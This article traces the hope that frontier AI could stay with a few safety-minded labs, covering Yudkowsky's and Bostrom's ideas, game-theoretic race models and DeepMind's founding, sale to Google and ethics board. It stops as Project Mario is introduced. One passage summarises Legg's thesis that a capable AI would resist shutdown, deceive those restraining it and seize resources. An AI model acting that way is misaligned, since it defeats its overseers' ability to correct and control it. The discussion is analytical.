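# The early hope that frontier AI could be confined to a few safety-minded labs, and how it eroded

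## What was the hope, and what had to be true for it to work?

From about 2010, several founders and funders of the leading artificial intelligence companies hoped that the most advanced AI would come from one project, or a handful, whose leaders took its dangers seriously. Such leaders would have little wish to race one another, so they would have time to make the technology safe. This hope contributed to the founding of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). The three now compete with one another and with many others.

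Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A race dynamic is a situation in which each developer becomes less cautious because it fears that the others will overtake it. A developer's lead is how far ahead it is of its nearest rival, usually measured in months. A safety-minded lab is a developer whose leaders say that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that avoiding this is part of their purpose, whether or not their conduct matches.

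### A small team that gets there first

The idea is older than any of the three companies. Its first organised form was the Singularity Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). (It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.) Wei Dai, a long-time critic, recalls in the discussion under Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that Yudkowsky first planned to build AGI as fast as possible, assuming it would have good values by default. Even then, Yudkowsky planned to keep the work in few hands. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that the new institute had no plans for open-source development and that a private research team would design the "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself.

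Within a few years Yudkowsky had given up the assumption about good values, and the goal became "Friendly AI", a system whose motives are benevolent and stay so as it rewrites its own code. The argument for leaving this to a small team is clearest in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, a majoritarian one needs most people, and a local one needs only a group with enough talent and money. Laws and professional norms are majoritarian, and they are enough only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought AI might fail this condition. If a system that could improve itself made a sharp jump in intelligence, the future would depend mainly on the first system to do so, much as humans came to dominate the planet even though chimpanzees are close relatives.

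If AI advances in a sharp jump, persuading most developers to be careful achieves little, because the one careless developer may be first. But a local strategy could also work in principle, with one group building Friendly AI before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. The group would have to succeed on its first try. Yudkowsky argued that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world. He also wrote that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs friendly. AI has improved through a long run of successive models from several developers, which so far looks more like the case without a sharp jump.

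The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2011) recorded that Yudkowsky planned to attend an AGI conference at Google, hoping to make connections he would later need for a Friendly AI team. In 2012, when the institute was still running on less than a million dollars a year, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, described the people such a team would need in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). Members should have the mathematical ability of medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They should be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI designs that could become more dangerous in the hands of researchers who cared less about safety. They should also be committed enough not to take what they knew to Google or a hedge fund. Muehlhauser conceded that the number of people who already qualified might be close to zero, and he proposed training people to meet the requirements.

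By 2013 the plan had loosened. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser described a compromise with Yudkowsky over the bylaws, under which MIRI would build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and admitted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of being first. That October the two discussed strategy with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that civilization was not handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". The work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but it would have to happen in a project that had, from the ground up, far more concern for safety than any he could see.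 He had never had much hope of bringing safety results to a careless project at the last minute.

The careful builder no longer had to be one particular institute, and a well-funded company could in principle fill the role.

### Bostrom's singleton and the common good principle

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the more general theory. He was already discussing the "singleton" on a mailing list in 1998 and looking for a good definition of it (Bostrom, 1998). *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a note published in a journal the following year, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. In discussions of AI labs, the word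 usually refers more narrowly to one project that builds AGI first and without a rival.

A singleton appealed to Bostrom because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as dangerous arms races. He thought one might arise if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used that lead to stop others from catching up. He considered it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form, but he called the question open.

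He was equally direct about the danger: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better ideas can come in from outside. Under a bad singleton, none of these remedies is available. He therefore raised the main objection to concentrating AI in a few hands when he set out the theory behind it.

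Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied this thinking to AI projects. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a set of reading-group notes, outlines the book's pages on collaboration. If several projects are close to success and the first will reap most of the benefit, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom had also modelled this possibility formally with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Collaboration should bring more safety, slower progress with more time to respond, freer exchange of safety ideas, and a fairer division of the gains. It is best to begin collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but at that stage few people think the project important.

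In the meantime, Bostrom proposed the "common good principle", which anyone could endorse without giving anything up. It held that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". One reader in the same group pointed out that everyone would favour the principle beforehand, but a party that gained an advantage was unlikely to share it with competitors.

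### Three versions of the hope

People who speak of "a few responsible labs" can mean rather different things by it.

The most ambitious version is a single project for all humanity, which would have no rival to race against. It might be an international collaboration, and Bostrom considered one with security so strict that it would be almost completely cut off from the world. Or it might be a company that gathers the best researchers, which is roughly what Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had in mind.

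A second version allows a few labs, provided that their leaders know and trust one another. It can work without any one lab winning, as long as each believes that the others won't overtake it if it slows down to fix a problem.

The third version accepts open competition. One cautious lab stays at or near the front, and its success sets the norms for the rest, because customers, regulators and new recruits come to expect the same standards from every developer. This version requires the weakest assumptions but also offers the least protection, since it aims only to improve how labs behave while they continue to race.

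### Five premises

For any of this to work, some mixture of the following had to be true.

1. Few can reach the frontier. Something has to keep other developers out, whether the cost, the scarcity of talent or the secrecy of the methods.

2. Those few share the concern for safety. Yudkowsky's point about defectors applies with full force here, because a single capable lab that does not share the concern can set the pace for all the others.

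3. Their lead is long enough to spend on caution. A developer six months ahead can devote up to six months to extra testing and still be first. If the lead is two weeks, two weeks is all the extra caution it can buy.

4. They can trust or check one another. Good intentions do little to calm a rival who cannot observe them, and they are no guarantee of competence. Dai's objection to the old plan was that nobody can rely on a small team's own checking when the team is aiming for speed and secrecy. Cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to examine, and some of the systems still turned out years later to be insecure, because an assumption in the proof was wrong.

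5. Their good intentions survive investors, parent companies and customers. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued in a response printed with *Superintelligence 28* that AI was already in an arms race in 2015, one that ordinary market competition could drive without any help from governments. He thought commerce might also pull the other way, if consumers rewarded ethical companies or if safer systems proved to be more useful ones.

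The three versions depend on these premises to different degrees. A single project can do without trust between rivals, but it depends heavily on the fifth premise, because no competitor would be left to correct it if its owners' aims changed. The circle of trusted labs needs all of the first four, and it probably could not survive the arrival of even one capable outside lab. A norm-setting lab can coexist with many competitors, but it has to stay near the front, which takes money, so it also depends on the fifth premise.

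The first premise is also in tension with the fourth, because secrecy helps keep the number of developers small but prevents outsiders, including the other careful labs, from checking the work.

### Early doubters

Some people who took powerful AI seriously never shared this hope. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea that a small team could pull away from everyone else, using the example of Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could speed up the making of better computer tools, and his group publicly demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and email in 1968. Despite this large head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of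 builders and users. If that holds for AI, the first and third premises are both doubtful.

Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, made a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Legg expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. The institute was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it was unlikely to build AGI first. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness can't be added later as a separate module, and that a researcher has to ignore rivals and time pressure to see what the problem requires. His reply did not explain how the slower team could finish first, though it may be sound advice on how to think about the problem.

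A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, expressed similar puzzlement that anyone would expect MIRI to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. It quoted Yudkowsky's 2011 remark that, as far as he could tell, nothing happened when governments tried to develop AI, though he acknowledged that this might change.

### Timeline, 2010 to 2026

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
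- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI as a non-profit.
- April 2018: OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
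- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Meta offers its LLaMA models to researchers, and the trained parameters leak online about a week later.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download and run.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives access only to selected organisations.

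## Why would fewer developers make a race less dangerous?

Those who hoped frontier AI could be confined to a few careful labs assumed that developers with fewer competitors would face less pressure to cut corners on safety. Since 2013, philosophers and economists have built formal models of such races, and most support this assumption. But in these models, a race between only two developers can still be very dangerous, and the size of the leader's lead matters as much as the number of teams behind it.

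### A race with n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score wins.

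Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. When a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The range µ reflects how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are about equally able and the one that skips precautions wins, but when µ is large, an able team can often win while taking precautions.

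Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s times e. The extra risk hurts the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. These two effects balance at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting safety, while the reward for cutting it stays the same.

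If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. More capable teams therefore take more precautions. The most capable team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when every team is weak. Averaged over the winner's possible capability, the probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] when it is above.

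When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams. It equals that gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the probability is that same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

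| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Every capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

At µ = 1, going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know. The increase is largest when they know nothing, because two teams then take no risks, while five accept a 60% chance of disaster. Knowing nothing is still the safest condition in every case compared, which surprised the three authors.

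Fewer teams are safer except at µ = 4 with private knowledge, where five teams are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of a large field is seldom weak. The capability above which a team takes full precautions rises from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five, so the winner takes some risk more often with five teams (24% of races, against 14%). But when the best of five falls below the cut-off, it is usually close to it and takes only a small risk. This is a weak argument for more competitors, because the difference is tiny and both races are fairly safe.

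Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. If five teams lower their enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, their risk at µ = 1 falls to 0, 0.54 and 0.39 in the three cases, which is no worse than for two teams at 0.5. This somewhat supports the version of the hope in which several labs stay safe because their leaders trust one another. The paper recommends both merging teams and building trust between them.

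### What a lead buys

In the public-knowledge case, the leader can add only so much safety before the second team has a reason to gamble. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety of 0.8. The second team could still win by dropping its own safety below 0.4. Its AI would then work at most 40% of the time, so the gamble is worth 0.4 at best. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.8, which is also 0.4, so it has nothing to gain from gambling. But if the leader added any more safety, the second team would do better by gambling.

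A lead of 0.4 therefore allows a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's attitude hardly affects this level, because even a leader who cares a great deal about safety can't exceed it without losing the race to someone less careful.

In this case extra teams do harm only by narrowing the gap between the top two. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. Anything else that helps the second team catch up, such as copying the leader's methods, would do the same harm even if no new teams entered. The model measures leads in units of capability, not in months.

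A long lead isn't always safe, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are strongly hostile, a larger gap can instead raise the risk. Armstrong's model excludes this case because its teams never prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

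### Two labs still race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 economics paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total pool, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, and the risk of "doom" (the paper's term) goes up.

They also found a critical market size above which the expected value of AGI to the firms turns from positive to negative, but the firms race for it anyway. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also lower the risk, because they can work on safety as well as speed. This is perhaps the most direct economic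 case for limiting the number of developers and then funding them well.

The most detailed numbers come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger for everybody.

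A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by some minimum amount, which Gan calls the hurdle. It equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving early, and π the share of the total value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because a fast lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's values, the hurdle for three labs is 8.3% a month, but it would be 0.25% if one common rule bound them all.

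| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range that starts at 25%. The comparisons between cases are therefore more useful than the probabilities themselves. They suggest that having fewer labs helps, but far less than an agreement among them. Cutting the field from five labs to two still leaves the chance of catastrophe above one half.

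In these calculations, if all labs move at the same pace, the total danger is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's own speed adds less to it as the field grows. When Gan also gave each lab a fixed danger of its own, he found that individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* suggests that if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. When one of N labs in an even race slows slightly, its rivals slow as well only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as what each surviving lab keeps anyway. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times as large with three labs and more than fifteen times with five. If the prize is smaller,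 the rivals speed up. When one of three labs slows by a larger amount, the other two do slow, but only part of the way, so the industry gets just a fraction of what a common rule would achieve. A single lab's example should therefore work best in a very small field, which is a problem for the version of the hope that accepts open competition and relies on one cautious lab to set the norms.

Gan's model also contains an argument against confinement. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and omit a good deal, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model excludes. Gan considers only the danger of losing control over AI, so the result doesn't address what malicious users might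 do with published methods. Still, secrecy gives each lab something to race for, a drawback its defenders seldom consider.

### When it helps to see one's rivals

Armstrong's team had concluded that knowledge of rivals tends to make a race more dangerous. In their 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. In its model of a race between two states, a better performance only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, luck alone decides the winner. As it grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

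Knowing a rival's capability then makes two competitors more careful if they are far apart and much less careful if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the plotted case, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance edge of 0.1 gives roughly a 65% chance of winning. Knowing nobody's capability, even one's own, is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but no real lab is in that position.

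Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Labs that keep their strongest models internal could frighten one another in a similar way.

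Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology is dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. The revised assumption probably fits AI better, since several companies train and run powerful systems at the same time.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, had described safety, without equations, as a collective action problem in which companies may all prefer a careful industry and still each spend too little on care. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust one another to keep their word, when they share the gains from it, and when a company that cooperates loses little if another does not. Liability law can also help by making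 a company pay for more of the harm it causes. None of this requires a small number of companies, although trust is presumably easier to build among a few.

### Three zones of trust

In the 2013 model, teams choose once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what might stop two such firms from slowing down.

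In their model, each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Every advance carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, so the danger ends only when both have stopped advancing. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning from what it has already built.

If each of two firms sees at once when the other stops, both stop in time. Past a certain point, a firm left racing alone would rather stop than go on. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. Some risk remains, because the two firms go at least as far as a monopolist would.

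Slow detection can undo this. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, even though both would be better off stopping. If detection is quick enough, the firms do stop, but they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that would keep racing whatever happens. Trust here is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop, and it falls into three zones. The percentages below follow from the paper's example values, with an average detection delay twice the average time a race would last before disaster.

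- Low trust, below about 9%: every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
- Medium trust, from about 9% to 17%: two willing firms may both stop at once, or both may race until disaster. Either outcome sustains itself, and neither firm will stop first on its own.
- High trust, above about 17%: stopping first starts to pay. Two willing firms may still fail to stop, but the chance of that shrinks quickly as trust grows. At a trust of 50% it is at most about 4%.

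These reassuringly low thresholds depend on how ruinous the example makes racing. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing forever.

Quicker detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses little by racing until the other has visibly stopped, and if both firms do that, neither stops. At a trust of about 8%, two willing firms can stop together when detection takes more than 2.3 times the average life of a race. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 times that life, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. When detection is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Moderately good monitoring could therefore be worse than poor monitoring, at least between firms that hardly trust each other.

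*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper a month later, allowed firms to pause and restart. In its model, safety research moves forward at a steady rate, and danger appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms just race when the danger is low, and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, both patterns are stable, and which one the firms end up in depends on what each expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down earns only 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to keep the race going.

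Restraint is harder to sustain when companies keep new models internal for some time before release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint may then survive only if the delay before release is short.

These results suggest that fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite. In its model, a greater potential catastrophe widens what it calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rivals rush to deploy even at an expected loss. The conclusions seem to differ because of what the loser keeps. Fudenberg and Koh's firms go on earning after they stop, so they have something to protect, while in the other model the winner takes nearly everything. Labs that sell similar products to many customers look more like Fudenberg and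 Koh's firms today, but a lab whose leaders expect a single decisive winner may behave like the rivals in the 2025 paper.

### People in a laboratory race

All of this describes what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simple race with real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and matched them in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units.

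Players who made unsafe choices risked losing everything at the finish, but only if they won or tied. The risk grew with their share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved almost exactly like those facing 60%, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. Players facing a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, did play more safely than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

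The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. In the simpler version of the statistical model, a player whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had about 2.4 times the odds of doing the same. This was the clearest pattern in the data, but it fell just short of statistical significance in the preregistered form of the analysis.

The paper has decent evidence that recklessness spreads between players, but only weak evidence for the effect in its title, that falling behind causes recklessness. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant (p = 0.113) when the model leaves out the player's first move. When the model leaves out the interactions between position and earlier choices, the estimate points weakly the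 other way. The experiment can't show whether fewer rivals would help, because every race had two players and each player's carelessness endangered only that player.

### What the models leave out

The models mostly assume that competitors agree about the danger. Real developers disagree, and some think catastrophe is very unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh's firm that never stops roughly represents such a developer. A small change to the 2013 model illustrates the damage it could do. Suppose the second team is sure that its AI will be safe without precautions. It then takes none, so the leader can stay ahead only if its own safety level is no greater than its lead. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can now have a safety level of at most 0.4, compared with 0.8 in the original model. Reducing the number of teams from five to two is therefore not very reassuring if one of the remaining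 two sees no danger.

The models also offer little guidance on who should win. Bostrom's worry about putting all the eggs in one basket appears only as enmity, the teams' dislike of a rival's success. If a single lab built AGI safely and then abused its power, the 2013 model would count that as a success. The models also count only a disaster's harm to the developers, so the pace that is best for the labs as a group may still be too fast for everyone else.

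For a plan that depended on there being few developers, the models' largest omission is the entry of new ones. Each model takes the number of competitors as given and describes how they behave. When there are few firms and AGI is still worth having, an outsider has good reason to join. Above the critical size, Dziuda's explanation applies to outsiders as well, since staying out does not protect them from a catastrophe. A new developer that distrusts the existing ones has a further reason to enter, even if its founders fear the race.

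## How did DeepMind try to be the one careful project?

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, they had little reason to fear new competitors, because most AI researchers thought AGI was too remote to work on. Hassabis hoped that the best people in the field would eventually form one team and finish building AGI. Most details of this hope come from Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Earlier reporting differs from the book in a few places.

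### A secluded group of scientists

Concern about the dangers of AI was part of DeepMind from the beginning. Hassabis met Legg in 2009 at University College London, where Hassabis had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience and Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, had tried to define a superintelligent machine mathematically, and it ended by considering what one might do. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book, the thesis warned that a capable machine pursuing almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown, deceive people who tried to restrain it, and gather more resources than its task required, all without malice. In a 2011 interview Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century", and at various times he put the chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. Hassabis had reached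 a similar view of the stakes less formally.

In 2008 Legg had told Yudkowsky that a small institute was unlikely to build AGI first. A company could hire more people, but it needed investors. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. He mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. He got it, and Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

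*Book review: The Infinity Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis did not belong to the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to "a secluded research center", where they would work only on safe superintelligence. The models were the Manhattan Project's secret site in New Mexico and the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains to save humanity. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, which suggests it was more a hope than a worked-out plan.

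Hassabis also thought AGI was too big for any one company or person, and wanted some form of collective governance. But the scientists at Los Alamos worked for a government at war, which could pay them, guard them and tell them what to do. It is unclear who would have had that authority over Hassabis's scientists, or why rival labs would have sent their best people to join them.

### What DeepMind asked of Google

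By 2013 DeepMind needed far more money than its first investors had given it. Thiel's fund decided not to lead the next round, and tianpan.co's summary says the company raised just over $25 million after aiming for $65 million. Hodson's sources instead recalled that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a business plan in which it would make games to pay for research. Either way, Google could offer computing power. Larry Page, its co-founder, told Hassabis that building the necessary infrastructure would take most of a career, and that Google had already built it.

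Reviewers disagree about whether DeepMind could have avoided the sale. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) finds it "difficult to imagine an alternative path". The LessWrong reviewer thinks there was one, since OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. That was much harder to see in 2013, when there were no AGI products and hardly anyone believed in AGI.

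Facebook offered more money than Google. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg and steered the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing, to see whether Zuckerberg thought AI mattered more. Zuckerberg was equally keen on all of them, and Hassabis turned him down. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that another reason for choosing Google was its promise of a neutral ethics and safety board, though he added that he had not been privy to the negotiations.

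The dinner tested whether a buyer understood how important AI would be, but not whether he thought it dangerous. Page passed easily, yet according to Mallaby he thought of digital intelligence replacing human intelligence as the next step in evolution and saw no need to prevent it.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $600 million. DeepMind had set three conditions:

- a board to oversee ethics and safety, with a say over how all of Google used DeepMind's technology;
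- no military use of that technology;
- operational autonomy, with headquarters in London and control over its own research.

Android Authority reported the first two well over a year after the sale, though it described the board as an internal Google committee. Hodson later learned of a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up before the sale. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology once that technology existed. One of his sources said all three founders sat on the board.

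DeepMind could enforce these remarkable terms only by acting against the company that owned it and paid its staff. Google and DeepMind never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone was keeping to the agreement.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met once, in August 2015. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, hosted the meeting at the headquarters of his company SpaceX. Hassabis and Suleyman came from DeepMind, and Page and Eric Schmidt from Google. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and other senior figures from the technology industry also attended. Hassabis argued for a single cooperative effort to build AGI instead of a race. The discussion lasted hours and ended without agreement.

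One reason was that the members disagreed about the problem, and a single careful project makes sense only to people who already agree that there is something to be careful about. Musk thought it would be a catastrophe if machines displaced people, and Page had called him a "speciesist" for it during an argument at a party.

The other reason was that some members had interests of their own. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, telling Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Four months after the meeting, he helped to launch OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was furious that the two had come as invited guests, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to "double-cross him". But Sam Altman had already written to Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first, so the idea of a rival cannot have begun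 at the meeting. The meeting may still have strengthened Musk's resolve by showing him how far DeepMind had got.

The oversight board therefore had the opposite of its intended effect. To judge whether DeepMind's work was safe, members had to know how advanced it was, which a potential competitor would also want to know. A board of people with no stake in AI would have avoided the problem, but in 2015 few such people knew enough about AGI to be useful. Hassabis and Suleyman had chosen wealthy technologists instead.

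Musk later dismissed the council as "basically bullshit", and Suleyman conceded that he and his colleagues made many mistakes in setting it up. Google replaced the board with a general set of AI principles, which allowed potentially harmful uses if the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. Yet in 2019 one of Hodson's sources still described the Ethics Board as solid legal protection for DeepMind. If this was the same board that Google had replaced, DeepMind had kept a legal right but had no working body to exercise it.

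### Project Mario

Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to change who controlled the company. Mallaby's book describes their effort, which they called Project Mario.

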